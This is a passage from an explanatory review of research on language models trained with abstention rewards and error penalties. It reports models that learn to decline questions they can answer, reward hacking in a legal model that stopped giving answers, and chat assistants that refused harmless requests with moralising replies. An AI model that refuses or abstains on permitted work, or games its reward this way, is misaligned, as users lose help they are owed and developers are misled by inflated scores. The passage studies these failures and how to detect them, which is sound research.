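The original model abstained on 2 percent of the problems. The collapse therefore begins at a ratio between 0.94 and 0.78, a little below the predicted 1.

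At 0.78, the model abstained even on problems it had originally solved in all eight attempts. Answering those would probably have earned nearly a full point each. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't force the collapsed model to answer, so they can't rule out that it had lost some ability. That seems unlikely to be the cause, though, because the answers it still gave became more accurate before it stopped answering altogether.

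At 0.94 the model became slightly selective. It abstained on 11 percent of the problems it had originally solved in at most five of eight attempts, and on 1 percent of the others. But the success rate on a problem doesn't fully determine whether a model abstains on it. At the two lowest penalties, the model kept answering most of the problems on which its original success rate was below the break-even probability.

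### Rising skill against vanishing attempts

Bottman and Oblomkov explain the survival at 0.94 by two competing effects. At first, every group that contains both answers and abstentions favours abstaining on average, so answers become rarer. Meanwhile, the remaining answers earn more when they are right, which teaches the model to solve more problems. Training starts to favour answering if the model's success rate passes the break-even probability while answers are still common, but if answers disappear first, the model has none left to learn from.

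The success rate could also rise without any learning if the model abstains on the problems that are hardest for it. This is less likely given the two runs with the lowest penalty, where the model hardly abstained but its accuracy still rose, from 0.71 to 0.79 within 40 steps in one run and from 0.73 to 0.79 within 60 steps in the other.

A stronger test would keep the initial incentives the same but stop the model from gaining by improving. Bottman and Oblomkov ran such a control, which they call a lottery, on logic problems written in the language Datalog rather than on abstention. In each problem, the model must decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules. The model earns 0.6 for saying that the statement follows, even without a valid proof. To earn r for saying that it doesn't follow, the model must also list everything that does follow, and a checker must accept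 the list. When the statement doesn't follow, claiming without proof that it does is a bluff with a guaranteed reward, much like "I don't know" in the mathematics runs.

The lottery gives a reward of r at random, regardless of the checker's result. The probability equals the model's success rate before training, which was 0.77 on the easier version of the task. The expected reward for an honest attempt therefore starts out the same as with the checker, but better attempts don't increase it.

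At a ratio of 0.95, the share of honest verdicts on problems where bluffing was possible fell in all four runs with the checker, to lows of 6 to 48 percent, then recovered to between 68 and 85 percent. In all four lottery runs, it ended at 1 percent or less. In the runs with the checker, the success rate had risen to about 0.87, which raised the ratio to 1.06 or 1.07.

In the nine matched pairs that started below 1, five checked runs survived, two collapsed and two ended in between, while all nine lottery runs collapsed. A difference in survival this large would arise by chance about 1.5 percent of the time. The two lottery runs that started above 1 survived, so random payment alone doesn't cause collapse. The comparison is good evidence that the five checked runs survived because they improved.

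Most of the improvement was real learning. By the end of the runs at 0.95, the model's accuracy on the problems it attempted was about 12 percentage points higher than before training. Choosing easier problems accounted for about 1 of those points.

The outcome becomes hard to predict near the threshold. At a ratio of 0.93, one checked run survived and another didn't, although they looked alike for the first 30 steps. The run that survived even fell further at first. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simulation to runs at other ratios and used it to estimate the odds of survival. For a harder version of the task at a ratio of 0.92, they predicted before the runs had finished that each checked run would have a 4 to 13 percent chance of surviving and that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three checked runs survived, and all three lottery runs collapsed.

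The same experiment would be easy to run on abstention. Each answer to a GSM8K problem would be marked correct with probability 0.70, regardless of its content. If the race explains why answering survived at 0.94, a model trained this way at the same penalty should stop answering. Until someone runs that test, the evidence for this explanation of abstention is the rise in accuracy and the analogy with Datalog.

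The race may also explain why Mohamadi and colleagues' logic-puzzle model recovered from heavy abstention at λ = 10 but abstained on everything at λ = 20. They have since trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on difficult competition mathematics. With no penalty, it got 88.6 percent of its answers right. At λ = 10, where the break-even probability is 90.9 percent, it abstained on 34 percent of the problems and got 95.8 percent of the rest right. If its accuracy before training was close to 88.6 percent, the initial ratio was about 0.97, in the range where the Datalog model recovered. However, they selected the version with the highest validation reward, so a collapse later in training would not appear in these figures.

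### How the two designs fit together

The abstention experiments in the two studies differ in ways that make them complementary:

| | Che and colleagues | Bottman and Oblomkov |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 80% hard and 20% easy factual questions | GSM8K problems, with no special mix |
| How the model abstains | one token at the start | "I don't know" at the end, after reasoning |
| What changes between runs | whether hard questions contribute reward | the error penalty |
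| Test of ability after collapse | 256 forced answers per question | none |
| Length of training | 8,000 steps | 100 steps |

Che and colleagues have the better evidence that abstention spreads to questions the model can answer, because they tested its ability after the collapse and removed the suspected cause. But the average graded success rate on their mix is below 40 percent, which gives a ratio of roughly 0.5, deep in the region where collapse is likely. The runs by Bottman and Oblomkov are much closer to the boundary of that region. They also show that a model can collapse when it reasons first and abstains in words, which Che and colleagues did not test.

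Other experiments by Bottman and Oblomkov offer some evidence on how the pressure spreads. In the Datalog model, they measured how far an update from one kind of problem would move the model's verdict on the other kind. The effect was about as large as on problems of the same kind, almost as if all problems shared one bias. Che and colleagues' theory assumes something close to this. In another test, they trained a coding model to judge whether programs had bugs, using only buggy programs. Within 30 steps it called every correct test program buggy, although it had recognized 80 percent of them as correct before. Both models had already learned to begin with a verdict, and neither experiment involved "I don't know".

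The collapse also occurs without language. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to cross mazes. Reaching the goal earned 1, reaching a safe square near the start earned a smaller reward, and hitting a wall or running out of time earned nothing. When the safe square earned 0.4, the network soon went there every time, even though every goal was reachable. This happened with both GRPO and RLOO, which, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

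Arora and colleagues then varied the reward for the safe square while training with RLOO. At 0.1, the network stopped using the square. At 0.2, it still solved some mazes but soon stopped improving, and at 0.3 or more it collapsed. They found that training worked when this reward was below the network's success rate, that is, when pr/b > 1. They attribute the collapse to gradients that vanish once a policy almost always chooses the same outcome. Vanishing gradients explain why the network stays at the safe square, but the ratio pr/b better explains why it goes there. RLOO could also lead a language model to abstain on every mathematics problem.

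### What small models and few runs leave open

All the abstention runs by Che and colleagues and by Bottman and Oblomkov use Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The survival at 0.94 comes from a single GSM8K run. Another run at the same penalty might collapse, since Datalog runs this close to the threshold sometimes ended differently when only the random seed changed. The exact boundary also may not apply to other training setups. Gao and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B started at a ratio of 0.68 on factual questions, lower than in the GSM8K runs that collapsed, and still answered 17 percent of the questions after training.

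Bottman and Oblomkov describe some of their collapses on GSM8K as apparently permanent, but they followed no run for more than 200 steps. Che and colleagues' 7B model was silent for about 6,000 steps before it recovered. The two studies trained differently, so their steps aren't directly comparable, but 100 steps is too short to rule out a late recovery.

Che and colleagues' question mix leaves out questions with a success rate between 35 and 90 percent. Real training data would include many such questions, which might help the model learn a gradual distinction between what it knows and what it doesn't, or might make the boundary harder to find. Che and colleagues also designed the mix so that answering every question loses points. That condition may be common, at least on difficult questions. AA-Omniscience, a public leaderboard, gives one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a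 wrong answer. When it launched in 2025, at least 33 of the more than 36 leading models it tested scored below zero. But developers choose training questions for different reasons than benchmark designers do, so the leaderboard doesn't establish how often training data meets the condition.

Neither study varied the strength of the KL anchor in its language-model runs. The tiny gradient that Che and colleagues measured shows that the anchor no longer affected whether the model chose to answer, but it doesn't show whether a stronger or differently designed anchor would have prevented the collapse.

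Both studies also trained their language models without ordinary GRPO's step of dividing advantages by the standard deviation. Che and colleagues tested this step separately by training a four-parameter gate on top of a frozen model with stored answers. As their theory predicts, the size of the penalty stopped mattering once there was less than about one answer per group. This confirms their calculation of the update, but the model's answers couldn't improve in this experiment, so it can't show whether a model would learn to solve the task before it learned to abstain.

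The division in ordinary GRPO could have changed the outcome for Bottman and Oblomkov. At their harshest penalty, in a group with two abstentions and six answers, it would lower the accuracy at which training favours answering from 0.90 to about 0.75, if every problem had the same chance of success. In both runs the model's accuracy passed 0.75 before it stopped answering, so it might have kept answering under ordinary GRPO. The division is less likely to have changed the outcome for Che and colleagues, because their hard questions had success rates far below 0.5 and training on them would still have favoured refusing.

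## What accuracy metrics show, and how to detect the exploit

Che and colleagues read the probability of answering directly from their models, so they could see when the models stopped answering. Most evaluations report only scores, and some common scores improve when a model stops answering questions it could have answered correctly.

### Accuracy when answered can rise as right answers disappear

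The share of all questions that a model gets right is a product of two numbers:

overall accuracy = coverage × accuracy when answered

A model can therefore raise its accuracy when answered without learning anything, by abstaining on the questions it is most likely to get wrong. If the drop in coverage outweighs this gain, the model gives fewer right answers than before.

This happened to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the mathematics test MATH500 after Zeng and colleagues trained it with an abstention reward of 0.8. Accuracy when answered, which they call PAQ, rose from 45.80 to 56.61 percent, while F1 fell from 45.80 to 12.67. These figures determine the coverage if F1 is the harmonic mean of overall accuracy and accuracy when answered. Zeng and colleagues took both measures from *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), whose results fit this definition. For example, *KnowRL* reports an overall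 accuracy of 2.33 percent, an accuracy when answered of 2.97 percent, and an F1 of 2.61, which is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies.

Let T be the share of all questions answered correctly and C the coverage. Accuracy when answered is T/C, and the harmonic mean simplifies to

F1 = 2T/(1 + C)

For the trained model, the share of problems answered correctly (T) is 0.5661 times the share answered (C). Combined with an F1 of 0.1267, this gives C = 0.126 and T = 0.071. Out of every 1,000 problems, the model answered about 126, getting 71 right and 55 wrong. Before training, it got 458 right and 542 wrong, so the trained model gave 387 fewer right answers and 487 fewer wrong ones.

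The original model was therefore right on roughly 44 percent of the problems that the trained model declined, if training didn't change accuracy on the problems it still answered. With an abstention reward of 0.8, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 80 percent, so abstaining on these problems earned more reward on average than answering them would have. But an average of 44 percent could include many problems that the original model almost always solves.

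The trained model was also poor at choosing what to answer. It answered 126 problems and got 57 percent of them right. It would have got about 46 percent right by picking problems at random, and 100 percent by picking only from the 458 it could originally solve.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme example. The researchers gave 500 SimpleQA questions to a model released by Ren and colleagues and to the model it was trained from. The released model had higher accuracy on the questions it answered, 5.71 percent against 2.00 percent, but it declined 93 percent of the questions instead of 10 percent, and the number of right answers fell from nine to two. Two right answers out of the 35 it gave are consistent with a true accuracy anywhere between about 1 and 19 percent, so the apparent improvement could be chance.

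This model was probably right to decline so often. Ren and colleagues' reward gives +2 for a right answer, +1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has the higher expected reward only if the chance of being right is above two thirds. On these questions that chance was about 2 percent, and wrong answers fell from 440 to 33. This isn't a case of the exploit, but it shows how little we can learn about a model that rarely answers from its accuracy on the questions it does answer.

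### What common measures give a model that never answers

The table shows six measures for the MATH500 results and for a model that abstains on every problem. W is the share of wrong answers, and all values are multiplied by 100.

| Measure | Formula | Llama before training | Llama after training | Model that never answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | T | 45.8 | 7.1 | 0 |
| Accuracy when answered | T/C | 45.8 | 56.6 | undefined |
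| F1 | 2T/(1 + C) | 45.8 | 12.7 | 0 |
| Rely | C(1 − W) + (1 − C)T | 45.8 | 18.1 | 0 |
| +1/0/−1 score | T − W | −8.4 | +1.7 | 0 |
| Mean training reward, r_u = 0.8 | T + 0.8(1 − C) | 45.8 | 77.0 | 80 |

Three of the measures fell after training and three rose. The mean training reward would have been higher still if the model had always abstained, because fewer than 80 percent of the answers it still gave were correct.

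Accuracy when answered is undefined for a model that never answers, because it divides zero by zero. Reporting it as a number can make this hard to see. For Llama on the AIME24 competition problems, Zeng and colleagues report an accuracy when answered of 0.00 at abstention rewards of 0.5 and 0.8. That could mean that the model's few answers were all wrong, or that it gave none.

F1 does go to zero when a model stops answering, but it sets a standard of its own for when to answer. Suppose a model answers a few more questions, with a chance p of being right on each. T grows by p for every unit that C grows, so F1 rises exactly when

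p > T/(1 + C)

The right-hand side is half of the current F1, so the break-even probability implied by F1 is at most 0.5, and for a weak model it is close to zero. If a model has a 70 percent chance of answering each question correctly and the abstention reward r_u is 0.8, it maximizes its reward by abstaining on everything, which gives an F1 of 0, while answering everything gives 70. A low F1 at r_u = 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that a model has abstained too much. A low F1 is stronger evidence at r_u = 0.2, where the break-even probabilities implied by the reward and by F1 are nearly the same. Llama's F1 on MATH500 also fell at that setting, to 33.6.

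F1 can also improve when a model guesses more. Amatya and colleagues gave 1,000 SimpleQA questions to the same Llama model before and after training with FactGRPO, a method for making long responses more factual:

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on SimpleQA | Right | Wrong | Abstained | F1 | +1/0/−1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 15.4% | 81.2% | 5.7 | −12.0 |
| After FactGRPO | 5.2% | 53.4% | 41.4% | 6.6 | −48.2 |

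The trained model had the highest F1 of the six models compared, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as the untrained one. Only about 4.5 percent of its extra answers were right, but that was enough to raise F1.

Rely, the reliability score that Gao and colleagues use, has a different fault. If a model has the same accuracy a on every question and abstains at random, the formula becomes

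Rely = C(1 + a − C)

This score is highest at a coverage of (1 + a)/2. A model that gets every answer wrong scores 25 if it answers half the questions and 0 if it honestly declines them all.

The fault is large enough to affect real comparisons. One of Gao and colleagues' baselines, R-Tuning, teaches a model to say "I don't know" to questions it seemed unsure about before training. On NaturalQuestions, R-Tuning raised Llama's Rely score from 44.3 to 49.3, while right answers fell from 38.7 to 24.8 percent of all questions. The untrained model was right on 41 percent of the questions it answered. If it had declined 29 percent of all questions at random, it would have scored about 49.8.

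"F1" can also refer to a different metric. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an "abstention F1", the harmonic mean of abstention recall (the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains) and abstention precision (the share of its abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions). A model that always abstains has perfect recall. If half of the test is unanswerable, its precision is 50 percent and its abstention F1 is 67. For comparison, the Llama model that Zeng and colleagues trained with an abstention reward of 0.5 had 70 percent recall and 61 percent precision on the GPQA questions in AbstentionBench, for an abstention F1 of 65.

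Recall and precision are more useful when reported separately. When Pan and colleagues trained Llama to prefer "I don't know" to wrong answers, it abstained too much on one set of questions, with high recall and low precision. Its accuracy on that set was 69.6 percent, compared with more than 87 percent for the other methods.

The simplest solution is to report the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, from which anyone can calculate the other measures. The ranking of two models can depend on the penalty for a wrong answer. Che and colleagues recalculated published results as T − λW, where T is the share of right answers, W is the share of wrong answers and λ is the penalty. They found eight pairs of models whose order reversed at penalties below 2.3. In one pair, a model with 16 percent accuracy scored higher than a model with 39 percent once λ exceeded 0.834. The order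 of gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA reverses at a penalty of 0.041.

### Why the score can approach zero from below

The mean reward in the error-penalty form is also a product. If a is the accuracy when answered, then

mean reward = C × [a − λ(1 − a)]

The bracketed term is the average reward for an answer. If it is negative, the mean reward rises as coverage falls, even if accuracy stays the same.

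For example, a model that answers every question with 20 percent accuracy at λ = 1 has a mean reward of −0.60. It can raise this to −0.06 either by improving its accuracy to 47 percent or by declining nine questions in ten at random, with no improvement in accuracy. A plot of mean reward looks the same in both cases, but a plot of coverage shows whether the model still answers every question or only 10 percent of them.

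With an abstention reward, the equivalent formula is r_u + C(a − r_u), so a collapsing run approaches r_u instead of zero. A training curve that levels off at exactly the payment for abstaining is therefore suspicious. If the curve levels off above that payment, the model must be earning something from its answers, but it may still be declining many questions it could answer. Llama's +1.7 in the table is an example.

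### Deciding what counts as an abstention

All of these figures depend on classifying responses correctly, and a model can learn to exploit the classifier. Gao and colleagues saw this when they used a language model to classify each response as right, wrong or an abstention. The trained model began to write ambiguous responses, which could be marked right if they contained the answer and uncertain if they didn't. They therefore use a fixed rule that counts any response containing "I don't know" as an abstention.

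Zeng and colleagues instead count a hedged response as an answer unless it follows the required format for uncertainty, so the same response could be an answer in their study and an abstention in the other. Judges also make mistakes. AbstentionBench reports an accuracy of 82.3 percent against human labels for the judge that Pan and colleagues use, so a change of a few points in the abstention rate may not be real.

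### Abstention by difficulty

The most direct sign of the exploit is rising abstention on questions the model used to get right. If abstention rises only on hard questions, the model may be following the break-even rule.

GRPO already produces the data for a rough version of this check. For each question, Pan and colleagues count the right answers n_c and wrong answers n_w in the group and estimate the model's chance of being right as

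n_c / (n_c + n_w)

They use this estimate to adjust the training signal, but a developer could also compare it with the break-even probability. The estimate becomes less reliable as abstention spreads, because it rests on fewer answers, and it cannot be computed when the whole group abstains. It may also be too high, because a model that reasons first may answer only when the reasoning went well, so the answers it gives can be better than the ones it withholds.

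Measuring difficulty before training, as Bottman and Oblomkov did with eight attempts per question, avoids these problems. Eight attempts are too few for a strict threshold, though. Even if a model gets all eight right, the lower 95 percent confidence bound on its success rate is only 69 percent. Showing that its success rate is above the 0.82 threshold for λ = 4.5 takes at least 15 right answers in a row, and the higher threshold for λ = 20 takes at least 62. A measurement from before training also doesn't show whether the model can still answer the question.

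### Forcing the model to answer

The forced-answer test measures the model's current ability directly. Che and colleagues used 256 answers per question and λ = 4.5. A question passed if at least about 86 percent of its answers were right, a threshold slightly above the break-even probability to allow for chance. They counted a collapse only when the median probability of answering the questions that always passed fell below half its starting value at consecutive checkpoints. They also restored the model from the steps where this happened and repeated the test, which ruled out a temporary loss of skill.

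This is the strongest check, because it compares the model's ability with the break-even probability question by question. It has three weaknesses.

- It depends on a clean way to remove the option to abstain. Che and colleagues had a special marker for this. With a model that abstains in its own words, a tester would have to change the prompt or write the start of the answer, and either could change how well the model performs.
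- It measures the average chance on a question, so it misses abstentions that are justified because one line of reasoning went wrong.
- If training has damaged the model's skill, its forced answers will be poor and the abstentions will look justified. Running the same test on the original model reveals this. Good forced answers from both versions mean that the trained model is declining what it can do. Good answers from the original alone mean that it has lost the ability.

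### Testing another model on the abstained questions

A cheaper alternative is to give the abstained questions to a similar model that rarely abstains. Zeng and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B on two multiple-choice tests. They took the questions that one copy, trained with their own adaptive reward, had marked as uncertain, and measured the accuracy of a copy trained with an ordinary binary reward:

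| Accuracy of the binary-reward copy | All questions | Questions the other copy declined |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 59.35% | 36.96% |
| MMLU-Redux2 | 87.62% | 55.08% |

(The figures for all questions match what Zeng and colleagues elsewhere list as accuracy when answered. The binary-reward copy abstained so rarely that its overall accuracy was only about one point lower.)

The abstaining copy clearly tended to decline the harder questions. Its published scores imply that it declined about 29 percent of GPQA-Diamond and 13 percent of MMLU-Redux2. The binary-reward copy must then have got about 67 and 91 percent right on the questions the abstaining copy answered, almost exactly the same as the abstaining copy itself. The abstaining copy's higher accuracy on the questions it answered therefore came almost entirely from choosing which ones to answer.

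Zeng and colleagues conclude that the abstentions reflect real limits of the model's knowledge. This is fair for GPQA-Diamond, where the model's 37 percent accuracy on the questions it abstained from is not far above the 25 percent expected from random guessing. The MMLU-Redux2 result is less clear. With 55 percent accuracy, the model would have done better on average by answering these questions, if right and wrong answers count equally in opposite directions. The model could also average 55 percent by nearly always knowing the answer to two questions in five and guessing on the rest.

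The check has other limits. The second copy was trained differently, so it may know things that the abstaining copy does not. Zeng and colleagues also applied the check only to a model that hadn't collapsed. In a complete collapse, the model abstains on every question, so the second model's accuracy on the abstained questions equals its overall accuracy. The warning sign would therefore be a second model that does as well on the abstained questions as on the others. Llama on MATH500 came closer to this than Qwen did. By the calculation above, the gap between answered and abstained questions was about 12 points, compared with 30 and 36 for Qwen.

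### Signals in the training log

Recording the make-up of each answer group takes no extra work. The groups to watch contain abstentions alongside mostly right answers, because there the model is declining a question it can probably solve. In a healthy run, abstentions should become rarer in these groups, as they did in Wei and colleagues' runs on CRAG.

Counting the groups with only wrong answers can mislead, because a group drops out of that count as soon as it contains one "uncertain". Zeng and colleagues report that such groups were common at the start of one Llama run on mathematics and then quickly vanished, and they describe the remaining data as cleaner. But groups with only right answers stayed at about 1 percent throughout, so the change could reflect more abstention as easily as better mathematics.

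The share of groups in which every reward is equal is another common log entry. It rises when whole groups abstain, but it rises late. If every output has the same probability of being an answer, the share of groups of eight that contain only abstentions is:

| Probability of answering | Groups with only abstentions |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 1% | 92% |

Rewards within a group are equal when its answers are all right, all wrong, or all abstentions, so these three kinds of group need separate counts. Even the count of all-abstain groups is ambiguous, since a well-trained model also produces them on questions it should decline. If a filter discards groups with equal rewards, the number of discarded samples is also hard to interpret because it can be high from the start. In a small test by Che and colleagues, groups with equal rewards used up the whole resampling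 budget at the first step.

Gradient norms are better for confirming a collapse than for predicting one. In Che and colleagues' runs, the reward gradient was zero in the collapsed 1.5B models and 131 in the 7B model after it had started answering again. But a batch also gives a zero gradient if the model gets every answer right, or every answer wrong without abstaining. While a model is still moving towards abstention, the gradient may be large and look normal. The logged norm should also exclude the KL anchor, because it can still produce a gradient by acting on the wording of refusals.

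Response length is another signal, and it is easy to measure. When Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with Ren and colleagues' method, four runs ended with the model declining 97 to 100 percent of the questions, and the average response shrank from 344 to 89 tokens. A drop in length alone doesn't identify the cause, because responses also became shorter in Gu and colleagues' runs, which didn't collapse.

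These runs also suggest evaluating frequently during training, because a weekly evaluation, or one at the end, could miss the whole transition. In one run, the average refusal rate rose from 0.9 percent in the first fifth of training to 16 percent in the second and 85 percent in the third. Che and colleagues' models stopped answering the easy questions within ten steps.

### Risk-coverage curves

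A risk-coverage curve shows how well a model's confidence predicts its errors, regardless of how many questions it answers. The tester sorts the questions by the model's confidence and plots the error rate among the most confident 10 percent, 20 percent and so on. If the error rate starts low and rises as less confident answers are included, the confidence is informative, and a developer could use it to choose a better threshold for abstaining. A flat curve means that confidence doesn't help decide which questions the model should answer.

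Even single points can be informative. On MATH500, Llama trained with the fixed reward of 0.8 answered 13 percent of the problems with 57 percent accuracy. With Zeng and colleagues' adaptive reward, the same model answered 74 percent with 61 percent accuracy. The second result is better on both measures, so no preference between caution and helpfulness could justify choosing the first.

Zeng and colleagues also traced part of such a curve for Qwen3-8B by sampling several responses to each question and abstaining if any of them expressed uncertainty. With one response, accuracy on answered questions averaged 81 percent across the two multiple-choice tests. With sixteen, it rose to 91 percent, while coverage fell from roughly 79 to 60 percent.

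This way of drawing the curve fails for a fully collapsed model, which abstains on every sample, so all questions tie in the ranking. The tester would need another confidence signal, such as the probability of the first token of an answer or the agreement among forced answers. A good curve also doesn't show that the model uses its knowledge, because a model could rank every question correctly and still decline to answer any of them.

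### A monitoring procedure

The following procedure combines the quick checks with the forced-answer test. Experiments support some steps, and others are inferences from the arithmetic above.

1. Before training, set aside a few hundred questions and sample enough answers to each to tell whether the model's success rate is above or below the break-even probability. Che and colleagues tested this with 500 easy questions.
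2. During training, record the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on these questions, separately for the easy and the hard ones. Several groups have tracked such shares. Checking every few steps at the start is an inference from how fast the collapses came.
3. Plot coverage and the average reward per answer beside the mean reward. If the mean reward rises only because coverage falls, go to step 5. This alarm is inferred, and its false-alarm rate is unknown.
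4. Count all-right, all-wrong and all-abstain groups separately, along with abstentions in groups whose answers are mostly right. Gao and colleagues and others have counted groups by their contents, but using the counts as an alarm is an inference.
5. If the probability of answering the easy questions falls below half of its starting value at two consecutive checks, force the current model to answer them. Che and colleagues tested both the criterion and the forced answers, on models with a special answer marker. Extending the test to abstentions in free text is an inference.
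6. Compare the forced answers with the results from step 1. If they are still above the break-even probability, the abstentions are not justified. If they have dropped below it, the model has lost ability, and the search for a cause should include the rest of the training. Che and colleagues tested the first case. The diagnosis in the second is an inference.

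## Cases under other rewards and in released models

The monitoring procedure above assumes a reward table with an entry for abstaining. A model can also stop answering under a reward that has no such entry, if responses without an answer earn as much as responses with one.

### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that ignored whether the answers were right. It depended only on how many citations, legal terms and words a response contained:

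reward = 1.0·c + 0.7·l + 0.3·w

Here c, l and w are the three counts, measured in standard deviations from the original model's average and capped at 3 in either direction. The prompt told the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", but the reward did not depend on that line. Sahoo and Shenk used GRPO with groups of eight, a KL anchor weighted at 0.02 and a limit of 256 tokens per response. The questions came from 16 tasks in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests.

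After 476 updates, they tested the model on 320 new questions:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right, of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with an answer line | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Right, when answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |

Accuracy fell on all 16 tasks, to zero on nine of them. Missing answer lines account for the whole drop, since the model gave an answer line on 10.9 percent of questions and got 65.7 percent of those right, which makes 7.2 percent overall. Its higher accuracy on the questions it answered is only weak evidence that it kept its ability, because with about 35 answers the true figure could be between 49 and 79 percent. On a separate set of 84 questions, the trained model answered five and got one right.

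The original model was barely better than a coin toss, so the collapse looks much smaller if each wrong answer loses a point. That score fell from about +10 to +3.5 points per hundred questions. Sahoo and Shenk logged it during training, and it stayed near zero as the model stopped answering.

### Declining to answer or running out of room

Sahoo and Shenk argue that never answering is the "optimal response" to any reward based on surface features, unless the reward penalizes leaving out the answer. Their proof assumes that the model can write equally long text, with just as many citations and legal terms, whether or not it commits to an answer. A policy that never answers then earns at least as much as any policy with the same surface features. It earns more than a policy that sometimes gives only "Answer: Yes", which scores about −1.1, while responses in the second half of training averaged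 about 1.0.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reward gives the model a reason to write more but no reason to withhold an answer. Never answering earns no more than writing the same long text and adding the answer at the end, since the words of the answer line also count towards the length. A fixed abstention reward r_u does give the model a reason to withhold an answer whenever its chance of being right is below r_u.

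The 256-token limit better explains the missing answers. The average response grew from 136 tokens at step 5 to about 250 in the second half of training, and ended at exactly 256. The reward for length rises until about 308 words, or roughly 400 tokens, so longer responses kept earning more until they reached the limit. The prompt asked for the answer last, so the answer was cut off.

Sahoo and Shenk say they cannot yet tell whether the model learned to avoid committing itself or ran out of tokens. In their conference abstract, however, they call the collapse strategic and rule out a failure of capability.

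The training log suggests that the token limit is responsible. If the last batch averaged exactly 256 tokens, every response in it reached the limit, and a response cut off mid-text doesn't show whether an answer would have followed. Sahoo and Shenk note that testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle the question. An easier check would be to count how many of the responses that ended before the limit contained an answer.

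In one example, the original model correctly replied "Answer: Yes" to a question about a contract. The trained model wrote 203 words about the severability clause, which keeps the rest of a contract in force if one provision is invalid, but didn't answer the question. Its response contained no citations and none of the legal terms that the reward counted, so length alone must have raised its score.

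Whichever explanation is right, this is reward hacking in the usual sense, because the reward rose as the responses became useless. It counts as abstention only if the model learned to avoid giving definite answers.

### Diagnostics for the legal model

Sahoo and Shenk tried four diagnostics:

| Diagnostic | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence Theater Score | how legal a response looks, from 0 to 1 | rose from 0.84 to 0.98 |
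| Goodhart Divergence Metric | recent correlation between the training reward and the score for correctness | −0.02 at the end |
| Regret Gap | rise in the training reward, minus the rescaled rise in the score for correctness | 1.10 at the end |
| Citation Plausibility Rate | average share of a response's citations that have a valid format | 0.107 at the end |

The Confidence Theater Score depended almost entirely on response length. Once most responses had reached the token limit, nearly all of them scored close to 1, so the score no longer distinguished between them. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic should not rely on the same features as the reward it monitors.

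The correlation stayed near zero throughout training. This correctly shows that the reward was unrelated to correctness from the start, but it doesn't show when the model stopped answering. The Regret Gap grew during training, but because the correctness score was almost flat, this growth mostly reflected the rise in the training reward.

The citation check failed in a different way. Sahoo and Shenk extracted 12 case names from the trained model's responses to the 84 questions, and all 12 had a valid format. Five were the same name, *Boxx v. Long*, which suggests a memorized pattern. Only a search of a case database could show which names were real. The average rate of validly formatted citations was still only 0.107, because a response with no citations counts as zero. In the conference abstract, Sahoo and Shenk report that 89.3 percent of the citations were implausible, a figure that appears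 to be one minus that average. In the full paper, they warn against reading the average as a rate of invented citations.

Counting the answer lines would have been simpler and more informative than any of the four. On the 84-question set, accuracy fell from 50 percent at step 15 to 33 percent at step 45, so a count in the first tenth of training would probably have revealed the problem. Sahoo and Shenk also suggest asking the model to answer first, so that the token limit wouldn't cut off the answer, but they haven't tested this. All their results come from one model and one training run.

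### Refusals under human feedback

Developers of early chat assistants had a related problem with refusals. They trained these assistants on human feedback. People compared pairs of responses, a preference model learned to predict their choices, and its score became the reward. Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful of two responses. The model could therefore learn what to avoid, but the data contained few examples of a good reply to a harmful request.

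Bai and colleagues concluded that a reply such as "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good harmlessness score. Giving this reply was also easy to learn, because the model only had to recognize harmful requests. In one of their earlier training runs, the model's harmlessness scores reached the upper end of the comparison data's range, while its helpfulness scores stayed in the ordinary range. They expected such a model to be very hard to provoke but not very helpful.

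The developers wanted the assistant to refuse to help plan a bank robbery, but its refusals spread to other requests. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later paper about the same assistant, reports that it often refused to answer controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could also get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The paper attributes this to crowdworkers having rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests.

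A refusal here works much like a rewarded abstention, because the model earns a dependable score without solving anything. Bai and colleagues partly corrected the imbalance by training on more prompts from the helpfulness data. This fits Che and colleagues' finding that rewards on one kind of question can change how a model treats another, but Bai and colleagues did not test that explanation with a controlled comparison.

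In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B using an ordinary preference model to supply the reward. When a user asked how much alcohol they could drink per day, the trained model replied that the question violated principles of personal responsibility and public health. When another asked how to get clothes for free, it lectured them on morality and the law. Sun and colleagues believe the model rejected anything that sounded risky because doing so earned a higher reward.

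They also trained the same base model with a preference model that estimates its own uncertainty, and subtracted a penalty from the reward when that uncertainty was high. This version answered both questions. Its replies also beat or matched GPT-4o's more often. Its highest win rate was 54.7 percent, compared with 49.1 percent for the ordinary version.

Two examples are too few to show how often the ordinary version refused harmless requests. Both come from its best checkpoint, saved before its win rate began to fall, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would still have released a model that refused some harmless requests.

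### Released models and stated penalties

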